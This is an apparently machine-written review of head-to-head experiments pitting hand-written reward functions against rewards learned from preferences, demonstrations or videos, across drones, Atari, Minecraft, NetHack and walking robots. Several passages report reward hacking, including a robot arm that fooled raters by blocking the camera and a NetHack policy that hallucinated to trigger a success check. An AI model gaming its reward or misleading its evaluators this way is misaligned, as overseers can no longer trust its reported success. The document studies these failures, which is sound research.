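# Hand-Specified and Learned Rewards: What Head-to-Head Experiments Show

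## What is compared and how to compare it fairly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores its actions, and training adjusts the system so that its later actions score higher. The trained system's way of choosing actions is its policy. People can write the reward function as a formula or program, or they can collect demonstrations or judgments of behaviour and fit the reward function to those. Researchers have tried both on the same task in simulated robots, video games, cars, recommender systems and language models. These experiments are the most direct test of the common view that complicated goals call for learned rewards.

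*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training strengthens the choices that led to reward, until the policy becomes "heater on below 70, off otherwise". People wrote only the reward, and training produced the policy. The reward has no term for electricity or wear on the switch, so it doesn't penalize a policy that turns the heater on and off every few seconds.

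### Written, learned and mixed rewards

A hand-specified reward is a formula or program that people write out in full, with no part fitted to demonstrations or judgments of behaviour. It can be one line long, like the thermostat's, or a sum of several terms. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) wrote such a sum to train a drone to fly vertical loops: 0.5 times its speed along a target circle, minus 3 times its distance from the plane of that circle, minus small penalties for jerky commands. The numbers 0.5 and 3 are weights, which the designer picks. This sum is also an example of reward shaping, which means giving partial credit on the way to a goal. An untrained drone almost never completes a loop by accident, so if it were rewarded only for finished loops, its reward would almost always be zero and it would learn very little.

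A learned reward is a function with parameters fitted to demonstrations, preferences or ratings. When that function is a neural network, researchers call it a reward model.

Many rewards are partly written by hand and partly learned. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, define a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, where people choose the features and the weights are learned from data. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, divide the work in the same way. For a car journey, a person works from the task description down to measurable quantities such as trip duration and trip cost, then answers questions about pairs of hypothetical trips. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Both count as learned rewards under the definitions above, though much of the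 thinking went into choosing the features. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead keep a complete written reward and add a learned correction to it.

A formula can also use human data without being fitted to it. For example, a program can score a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one, or check a model's final number against an answer key. Both programs are hand-specified because they have no fitted parameters, even though people had to produce the reference answers. A program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier.

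Rewards are harder to classify when a trained model applies a rule that people wrote. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses text-recognition software to check whether a picture satisfies its prompt. The software was trained to read text, not to judge pictures, so this reward still counts as hand-specified. A rule like "the answer should be polite", scored by a language model, is harder to classify. People wrote the rule, but the model's politeness scores depend partly on its earlier training on human judgments. For rewards like this, knowing which part people wrote and which part was learned from data matters more than the label.

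### How judgments and demonstrations become a reward

The usual raw material is the preference label, a record of which of two behaviours or answers a judge preferred. To turn labels into a reward, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Add up the reward over all the steps of behaviour A and call the total R(A); do the same for B. The chance that the judge prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

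P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose A's total is 2 and B's is 1. The difference is 1, and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the model's predicted chance that a judge picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same chance, because only the difference matters. Totals of 4 and 2 would give 0.88, since a wider gap means a more predictable choice.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, since the labels are known and the rewards are not. The procedure starts from arbitrary parameters and computes the chance of each choice the judge made. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of that chance. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also assumed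 that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance of A from 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the damage from careless labels. Many experiments replace the human judge with a program that computes synthetic labels from a reward the researchers already know.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what is good in it. They may instead judge how far the actions fell short of the best ones available, a quantity called regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the two assumptions on human labels for a simulated delivery task. The regret version led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few labels, but both versions led to it when there were many. So the standard formula is a workable approximation, and its errors matter most when labels are scarce.

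Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Palan and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstrator producing a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward, so better trajectories are more likely but never certain. Reward weights that score the demonstrated trajectories highly then become more plausible. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward, and that the resulting policy struggles to outperform the demonstrator. People also do not always demonstrate what they want from a machine. Earlier work cited by Palan and colleagues found that people prefer autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves.

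When the policy is a language model, training usually starts from an already capable model and subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from their starting values. A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour but limits how much training can raise the reward.

### The argument for learning the reward

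Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how anyone would construct it. A simple approximation, they warn, will often produce behaviour that "optimizes our reward function without actually satisfying our preferences". They wanted a method for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior", and one that is "economical with user feedback". Their argument breaks down into four claims that experiments can test:

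1. For many goals, people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it.
2. Training exploits written rewards: it finds policies that score well on the formula and do badly on the goal.
3. People can supply enough judgments at an affordable price.
4. Policies trained on learned rewards therefore come closer to what people want than policies trained on written ones.

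The drone experiment provides some direct evidence on recognising good behaviour versus writing a formula for it. The person who designed the reward formula also labelled 1,000 pairs of simulated flights. Excluding ties, the designer's choices matched the formula in 60.7% of pairs, where coin tosses would have matched in about half. This result comes from one person and one formula. It also doesn't show whether the choices or the formula were wrong because, as Merk and colleagues point out, a viewer sees the shape of a flight but not its rotation rates or energy use.

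Exploitation certainly happens. A reward that stands in for the real goal is a proxy reward, and scoring well on it while doing badly on the real goal is reward hacking. Palan and colleagues cite a simulated car that was meant to keep up its speed on a highway but learned to spin in circles, and a simulated robot that was meant to slide a block across a table but slid the whole table. But a learned reward is a proxy too. Lambert describes a common pattern in language models where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Kaufmann and colleagues, who favour learning from feedback, call its ability to solve such problems "debated", partly because a policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. A list of broken formulas is therefore not enough for the second claim to support the argument, which also needs evidence that learned rewards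 break less often or less badly.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. Merk and colleagues trained a policy with 1,000 human labels in 4 hours 43 minutes from start to finish. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, however, say large preference datasets are often prohibitively expensive. These statements are compatible because the cost depends on the task. Anyone can compare two-second clips of a walking robot, and a few thousand comparisons may be enough, but other tasks need far more labels, or judges whose time is expensive.

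The last claim does not follow from the other three, because even when a goal is hard to write down, the available labels may be too few or too noisy to do any better. Only a head-to-head comparison can settle it. In the best-known early experiment, Christiano and colleagues aimed "not to outperform" training on the true reward on their benchmark tasks, but to do nearly as well without access to it. That tests whether labels can replace a good formula, not whether they beat a bad one.

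### Conditions of a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, two policies should differ only in the reward that trained them. They should use the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training, and each training run should be repeated enough times, because results can vary a lot with the random starting point. For example, Merk and colleagues report an average score of 432 for the written drone reward over three runs, with a standard deviation of 191.

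The simulator can bias the comparison. In many simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal even to a policy that receives no reward. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings so that human labels would be the only guidance. They also removed the penalty on large torques from the written rewards, because raters cannot see torques in a video. Both changes are defensible, but removing the torque penalty makes the written reward easier to match using labels.

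Human effort is harder to equalise than computing power. A written reward may take five minutes or be the result of long refinement. For this reason, *RDA* (2026), which presents a system that designs rewards automatically, includes two human baselines. One gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and serves as a lower bound. The other is the benchmark developers' own dense reward, with separate terms for goals such as keeping balance and getting closer to the target. Beating the success-only reward is weak evidence that a method would beat a reward written by a competent engineer.

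*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-tuned and learned reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a craft must touch down between two flags. The reward has eight written features, each with a weight. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tried to tune the weights by hand to suit an expert's preferences. Only six of them could see a score for how well their current weights agreed with the expert's choices. The researchers also fitted the same eight weights to 148 preference labels from that expert, once with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and once with a new loss that gives less influence to labels the model cannot fit. They then used the same algorithm to train policies on every set of weights, and measured the share of landings with at least one leg on the pad.

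| Source of the eight weights | Share of landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Simulator's default reward | 1.00 |
| Fitted to preferences, new loss | 0.70 |
| Hand-tuned with the agreement score | 0.63 |
| Fitted to preferences, standard loss | 0.50 |
| Hand-tuned without the score | 0.20 |

The learned reward clearly beats the unaided practitioners' rewards but clearly loses to the default weights. Every row uses the same features, training algorithm and evaluation measure, so the hand-written rewards differ only in how well people chose the weights. The practitioners made a real effort, revising their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. But they saw only 15 of the 148 labelled pairs, and they could not train a lander between revisions, which is how designers normally discover their mistakes. The groups were also small, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.63 is well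 within the noise.

Muslimani and colleagues chose a good measure. Anyone can check whether a landing was on the pad, and landing there is not the total of either reward. Many comparisons instead score both policies by the written reward, so the policy trained on the learned reward normally can't win. Training on a written reward is a search for the policy with the highest average score on it, and if the search succeeds, no other policy can score higher. When the labels are synthetic and come from the same formula, the learned reward is an estimate of that formula, and even a perfect estimate would only produce a tie.

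In the drone experiment, for example, the reward learned from synthetic labels reached 382 points, or 88.4% of the written reward's 432. That figure measures how much of a known formula 1,000 labels can recover. It doesn't measure whether the loops looked better, and the formula's own designer disagreed with it on about two pairs out of five. A learned reward can still sometimes outscore the written one, because real training often stops short of the best policy and a learned reward that gives credit earlier can guide the search further. Christiano and colleagues saw this on some tasks.

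People sometimes prefer behavior that a hand-written reward scores lower, even when they can see the scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robot-learning paper, five volunteers compared pairs of clips with the written reward's total displayed above each clip. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. If the aim is to please people, the written reward is therefore a poor measure of both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on a learned reward.

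Scoring both sides with the reward model merely reverses the bias. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe distance measures that compare two reward functions without training any policy, but using these to test accuracy still requires a trusted reward for comparison. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* offers a more practical safeguard, separating the training metric from a set of other evaluators used only at test time. Palan and colleagues asked the people who had taught the robot to rate how well it had learned what they wanted. This is the right question for a personal robot, but it somewhat favours the learned reward because the same people supplied the training data. It also misses anything a viewer cannot see.

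A checkable event such as a landing avoids most of these problems, but such events exist mainly where the goal is easy to state. People can then use the event itself as the written reward, as the success-only baseline in *RDA* does. The scrambled egg has no such event, so it can only be evaluated by human judgment, which is also the source of a learned reward. The fairest comparisons are therefore mostly on tasks where the case for learned rewards was already weakest.

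## Game scores and simulator rewards against human preferences

Video games and robot simulators come with a written reward, which makes them convenient for testing learned rewards. Researchers can hide the game's score from the policy, train it on people's judgments, and then check how many points it earned. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and many later experiments use the same method.

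### How the labels train the policy

The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. The second takes pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The third refits the reward model to the labels collected so far. Training on the updated model changes the policy's behaviour, so raters see new kinds of clips.

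Raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, so a run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of what the policy did. To use their time well, Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different samples of the labels and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, random pairs worked better. Using clips was more important than choosing pairs this way. With single frames, the robot tasks would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results.

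The experiment had three arms: human labels, synthetic labels computed from the written reward, and ordinary training on the written reward. The synthetic labels and the written reward express the same goal, so if the synthetic arm does worse, information was lost in the comparisons. If human labels then do worse than synthetic ones, the raters made mistakes or wanted something else. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the on-screen score because a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it.

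The raters, mostly contractors, followed short written instructions rather than their personal preferences. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Their labels therefore reflected a goal that someone had already specified in words.

### Simulated robots

With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the written reward on all eight robot tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned reward did slightly better than the written reward it was copying. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since a reward model tends to reward any behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

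On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones. Raters were told to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. A heavier bonus might have closed the gap, in which case the result would reflect poor weighting in this reward more than a limit of written rewards in general.

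The human results also rest on little data. Each human curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks. Removing the torque penalty would also matter on a real robot, since someone who only watches clips can't teach it to avoid straining its motors.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues provide much better human data in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, with ten training runs per condition. Fifty people labelled every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. The table gives each policy's return on the written reward as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on that reward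 earned at the same stage.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of labels | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human and synthetic labels did about equally well until the labelling stopped. After that, those trained on synthetic labels did better, by a wide margin on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour looks close to right. A viewer may see no meaningful difference between two good clips that a formula still scores a fraction of a point apart.

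Human labels worked better at first. After one round of labels on identical clips of near-random movement, policies trained on human labels reached 0.87 on walking, against 0.69 for those trained on synthetic labels. The human labellers had called many pairs a tie, while the synthetic labeller always recorded a full preference, even when one useless movement scored only slightly higher than another.

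The data don't support fixing the late problem by keeping only labels on which raters agree. Agreement among raters rose during training, while their labels became less useful relative to synthetic ones. In a test on the first round, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs.

The policy that learned the "walk" task from human labels ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Metcalf and colleagues had reused the 2017 walking instructions, which specify movement to the right but don't mention gait, so raters who followed them had no reason to object to running. Incomplete instructions can make a learned reward incomplete, just as a missing term does in a hand-specified one.

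### Atari scores

Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,500 human labels per game, from contractors who had first played it for five minutes. The synthetic labels show how much of each score the comparisons could recover:

- In Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, 3,300 synthetic labels matched the true score or came close.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels got near the same level eventually, but learning was slower.
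- In Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, although the policies clearly improved. In Breakout they reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven labelling that concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips under two seconds long are hard to follow in that game. *Learning through human feedback*, a 2017 blog post by three of the researchers (Leike, Martic and Legg), lists both Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all", which is a harsher assessment of Breakout than the paper gives.

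The success for human preferences was Enduro, a driving game that gives points for overtaking. An untrained policy presses buttons at random and hardly ever overtakes, so the score and the synthetic labels computed from it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. Human raters, however, preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the score.

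This win depends heavily on the learning algorithm, though, because human labels solved an exploration problem that a different algorithm could also solve. Christiano and colleagues used a version of A3C, and they note that their Enduro result is comparable to what an older algorithm, DQN, achieves from the plain score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later switched to DQN and got about 1,600 points in Enduro from synthetic labels, where the A3C system had got 0.

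Ibarz and colleagues tested six games from the earlier work and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which points are rare and hard to find. Their policies started by imitating an expert player. Their reward model learned from 6,800 synthetic labels, plus automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the policy's early attempts. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the same algorithm trained on the true game score.

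| Game | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward is ahead in two games out of nine, and in Seaquest an agent trained on it scores 4% as many points as one trained on the game score. One reason is that a preference label doesn't record the size of a difference. Comparing clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as comparing clips worth 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the reward model failed to learn how many more points come from collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than from shooting enemies. The set-up also contributed to the low score, because the researchers had replaced the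 end of a game with a small penalty. A submarine that never came up for air gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost from the penalty.

Ibarz and colleagues object that the table doesn't compare like with like, because their labels covered less than 1% of the policy's experience and the true score covered all of it. The objection is weak for games, where the score is available without extra effort and is the better reward to train on if the goal is to score points. The Lunar Lander experiment by Muslimani and colleagues came out the same way as the comparison in the table.

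Training on preferences alone also made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye until the expert's demonstrations were added. Raters can only compare what the policy does, so if it never does anything valuable, they have no good behavior to prefer.

### When people and the score disagree

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the synthetic labels with human ones. The human labels worked about as well in most games, better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

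This is partly because raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Raters were also teaching a different goal from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the score has no penalty for dying, but raters marked down clips in which the character died, so the character became passive and avoided risks.

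These raters gave credit for partial progress, which had worked so well in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues found that such credit often produced "reward pits", where the policy repeats some approved movement and gets no further. They conclude that people are bad at shaping rewards, while Christiano and colleagues had presented human shaping as an advantage. Both are right about their own games, probably because a car that keeps gaining on the traffic will eventually overtake it, whereas a paddle can keep hitting a ball forever without winning a point.

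The timing of the labels matters too. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all of them at the start of training, when the policy still played badly. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Leike and colleagues explain that the policy had reached situations with no labels, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable and can be too high. Ibarz and colleagues saw similar exploitation when they trained new policies on a frozen reward model, but found no lasting cases while raters kept labelling. The game's own score doesn't depend on continued labelling, because the program computes it the same way however the policy plays.

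### A backflip with and without a formula

Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that, unlike these benchmarks, had no existing score, and labelled the comparisons themselves. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the car learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

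The paper presents these as behaviours for which it is unclear how to write a reward. But a footnote in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, describes an attempt to write one for the backflip. It took two hours, and the formula fits on one line:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

"Motor effort" here is each motor's command multiplied by the speed of its joint, summed over three joints. The reward depends mostly on spin, and the other terms make spin worth more when the robot is high up, pushing hard or travelling backwards. No term covers the landing. The robot learned to flip, but the post describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human feedback.

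This is one of the few direct comparisons on a goal that people can recognise by sight, and the learned reward did better on both time and quality. But the evidence is anecdotal, because it covers only one behaviour and one formula, and the people who judged the elegance were judging their own method. Nobody spent a third hour on the formula, for example to add a term for landing upright.

The same post reports that human raters misjudged a robot's behavior. The robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

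### Learning a Minecraft reward from videos

Every new task in these experiments needs new labels. One way to avoid this is to learn from existing data. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short Minecraft clips from YouTube, each paired with its spoken narration. Players had in effect demonstrated tasks while describing them, and the model learned which words go with which footage.

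To turn this into a reward, the system compares the last 16 frames on the policy's screen with the task description, such as "milk a cow", and with several wrong descriptions. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the right description minus the probability of guessing it at random, or zero if the result is negative. With four descriptions, the chance of a correct random guess is 0.25, so a probability of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.35.

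Without this small hand-written step, the policy trained on the raw probability, and its success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero. On tasks with objects that don't move, such as a portal, the raw probability taught the policy to stare at the object from a distance, so Fan and colleagues rewarded increases in the probability instead.

For eight tasks they also wrote rewards by hand. The formula for hunting a cow gives 200 for success, 5 for every hit, and a small reward for getting closer to the cow. A third set of policies received only a bonus for success. The policies trained on MineCLIP received the success bonus too, so their reward was partly written by hand. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

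| Task | MineCLIP plus success bonus | Hand-written reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

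In Fan and colleagues' table, the learned reward beats the hand-written one on two tasks, though they call it competitive and say that it wins on three. The third win, on the zombie task, came from a simpler version of MineCLIP that never succeeded at hunting cows or sheep. On average, the learned reward reaches 37% and the hand-written one 45%.

They also report that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.40) and conclude that the two are comparable. That conclusion is too strong for only eight tasks. The same eight differences give a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points worse to 12 points better for the learned reward, so it could be considerably weaker even though the difference is not significant. Individual results also varied a lot. For example, the written reward's 48.3% on cows has a standard deviation of 36 points.

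Even so, it is impressive that MineCLIP matched hand-written rewards on some tasks, because the formulas for the animal tasks used the exact distance to the animal, taken from inside the simulator, while MineCLIP had only the screen image. MineCLIP also beat the bare success bonus by about 30 points on average. These results depended on training with Minecraft videos. A general image-and-text model without that training led to no successes on any of the eight tasks, which made it a worse reward than the success bonus alone.

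Better data might have helped further. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that the narration in the original data often didn't match the footage. Retraining the same model on a cleaner set of videos improved results on all the hunting tasks.

The strongest evidence for MineCLIP comes from four tasks for which Fan and colleagues had no hand-written reward, including digging a hole and laying a carpet. Policies trained on MineCLIP succeeded at those two more than 90% of the time. MineCLIP also did the scoring, so the figure is meaningful only if that scoring is accurate. People had separately sorted 200 attempts at each task into successes and failures, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. However, people chose the attempts used in that check, so it is weaker evidence that MineCLIP can accurately score a policy trained to maximize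 its reward.

### Learning a NetHack reward from a language model

A language model can also stand in for the human rater. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Motif*, using NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that prints short messages such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" For each pair of messages, they asked the language model Llama 2 which one suggested better play. They then trained a small reward model on 500,000 such pairs.

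Here, too, people wrote part of the reward. The system ignores messages that score below the median, and it cuts the reward steeply each time a message repeats within a game. Without the second rule, the policy got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its controls didn't support.

Policies trained only on this learned reward earned more points than policies trained on the game's score, and combining the two rewards worked better than either alone. Policies trained on the score fell short of the best possible play because they rushed down the stairs, where new levels offer quick points, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. The learned reward gave credit for opening doors and winning small fights, which help later in the game, and policies trained on it survived longer.

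The game's score still influenced the learned reward indirectly. The messages came from policies trained on the score, and the standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer play that raises it, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The learned reward worked well without that hint, but significantly better with it.

The two rewards led policies to treat the player's pet differently. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the player more. Policies trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, while those trained on the learned reward did so 33.4% of the time, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Few human players would kill the pet, and nobody had to write a rule against it because Llama 2 already gave messages about attacking it low ratings.

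Adding a learned reward to a written one can also go wrong. In one task, the policy earns a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Training on the written reward alone made no progress. With both rewards, the policy succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters look like other creatures, and when one looked like the oracle, the program counted the task as done.

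The flaw was in the written success check, but the policy became skilled enough to exploit it only because of the learned reward. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that success no longer counted during a hallucination, the policy found the real oracle, though less often. Rewording the prompt to Llama 2 while keeping almost the same meaning also led the policy to go down and look for the oracle as intended. A designer could not have known from reading the two prompts which one would lead to the trick without training a policy on each.

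## Expert-tuned reward terms against demonstrations in walking robots and cars

A very short reward is enough to make a simulated robot walk at a given speed, but the resulting movement would often damage a real robot. Engineers therefore add terms for how the robot moves, such as penalties for hard footfalls and jerky commands, and tune the weights over many trials. Alternatively, they can record an animal or a person who already moves well and learn this part of the reward from the recording. Engineers of self-driving cars can likewise tune a planner's reward by hand or fit it to recordings of human drivers.

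### Thirteen written terms against 4.5 seconds of dog motion

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, made this comparison on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. The robot receives a commanded speed and turning rate and has to match them. Every policy in the experiment trained on the same kind of hand-written task reward:

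task reward = w₁ × e^−(speed error) + w₂ × e^−(turning error)

Each exponential is 1 when the error is zero, 0.90 when the error is 0.1 metres per second, and 0.37 when the error is 1 metre per second.

Some policies received only this task reward. Others also received 13 style terms from a reward that the roboticist Nikita Rudin and colleagues had published. Twelve of these terms discourage unwanted behaviour, including bouncing, tilting, collisions, large torques and abrupt changes of command, and the other rewards long steps. For the remaining policies, Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 terms with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They converted the dog's motion to the A1's proportions before training.

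The learned style reward comes from a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the dog's motion from the policy's. Its input is a pair of consecutive states, each with joint angles, joint speeds and body speeds, and its output is a number D. Training pushes D towards 1 for pairs from the recording and towards −1 for pairs from the policy. The policy then earns:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

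A movement with D = 1 earns the full style reward of 1, a movement with D = 0 earns 0.75, and a movement with D = −1 earns nothing. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the task reward. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so as the robot becomes more dog-like, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences to distinguish the robot's movements from the dog's.

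*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called adversarial motion priors (AMP), for animated characters. The discriminator doesn't compare the robot's motion with a particular moment in the dog's recording, so the robot can walk at speeds that don't appear in it.

The results in the table are from simulation. Cost of transport is the mechanical power of the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so a robot with a lower value uses less energy per unit of weight to travel the same distance.

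| Measure | Style reward | 0.4 m/s commanded | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed | Learned from the dog | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Measured speed | 13 written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Measured speed | None | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport | Learned from the dog | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport | 13 written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
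| Cost of transport | None | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policies trained with the learned and written style rewards both missed the commanded speed by 0.06 metres per second on average. The dog-trained policy was always too slow and the other always too fast. But the dog-trained policy used 21 to 32 percent less energy. (The paper's text gives the written reward's highest energy use as 1.65, but the table gives 1.54.) The small differences in speed can't explain the saving, because the energy use of the policy trained with the written reward hardly changes between 0.88 and 1.67 metres per second.

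The policies with no style reward matched the commanded speed best, so an evaluation that measured only speed would have ranked them first. But they moved by vibrating their feet against the ground, which works only because the simulator's physics is inaccurate. Escontrela and colleagues considered this motion too violent to try on the real robot.

The hand-written reward terms removed most of the wasted energy. At 0.4 metres per second, they reduced the robot's cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) from 14.03 to 1.54. Replacing them with a reward learned from dog motion data lowered it further, to 1.07.

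### Why the dog data saved energy

Rudin's reward penalises torque with a weight of only 0.00001 and has no term for mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. Training on dog data made the robot efficient without an explicit reward term for efficiency. Escontrela and colleagues think this is because dogs evolved to move efficiently. The robot also learned when to change gait. The real A1 switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, much as animals do to save energy.

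This is a better argument for learned rewards than most of the game results, because the recording of the dog supplied a gait that was already energy-efficient, and raters can't judge energy use from a clip.

Once engineers know that energy matters, however, they can easily write a term for it. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) penalise the power at each joint of a humanoid robot with one line in a list of nine penalties. Escontrela and colleagues did not test whether adding such a term to Rudin's reward and retuning it would close the gap. Their experiment therefore shows that a few seconds of data beat a respected published formula on energy use, which the formula left out.

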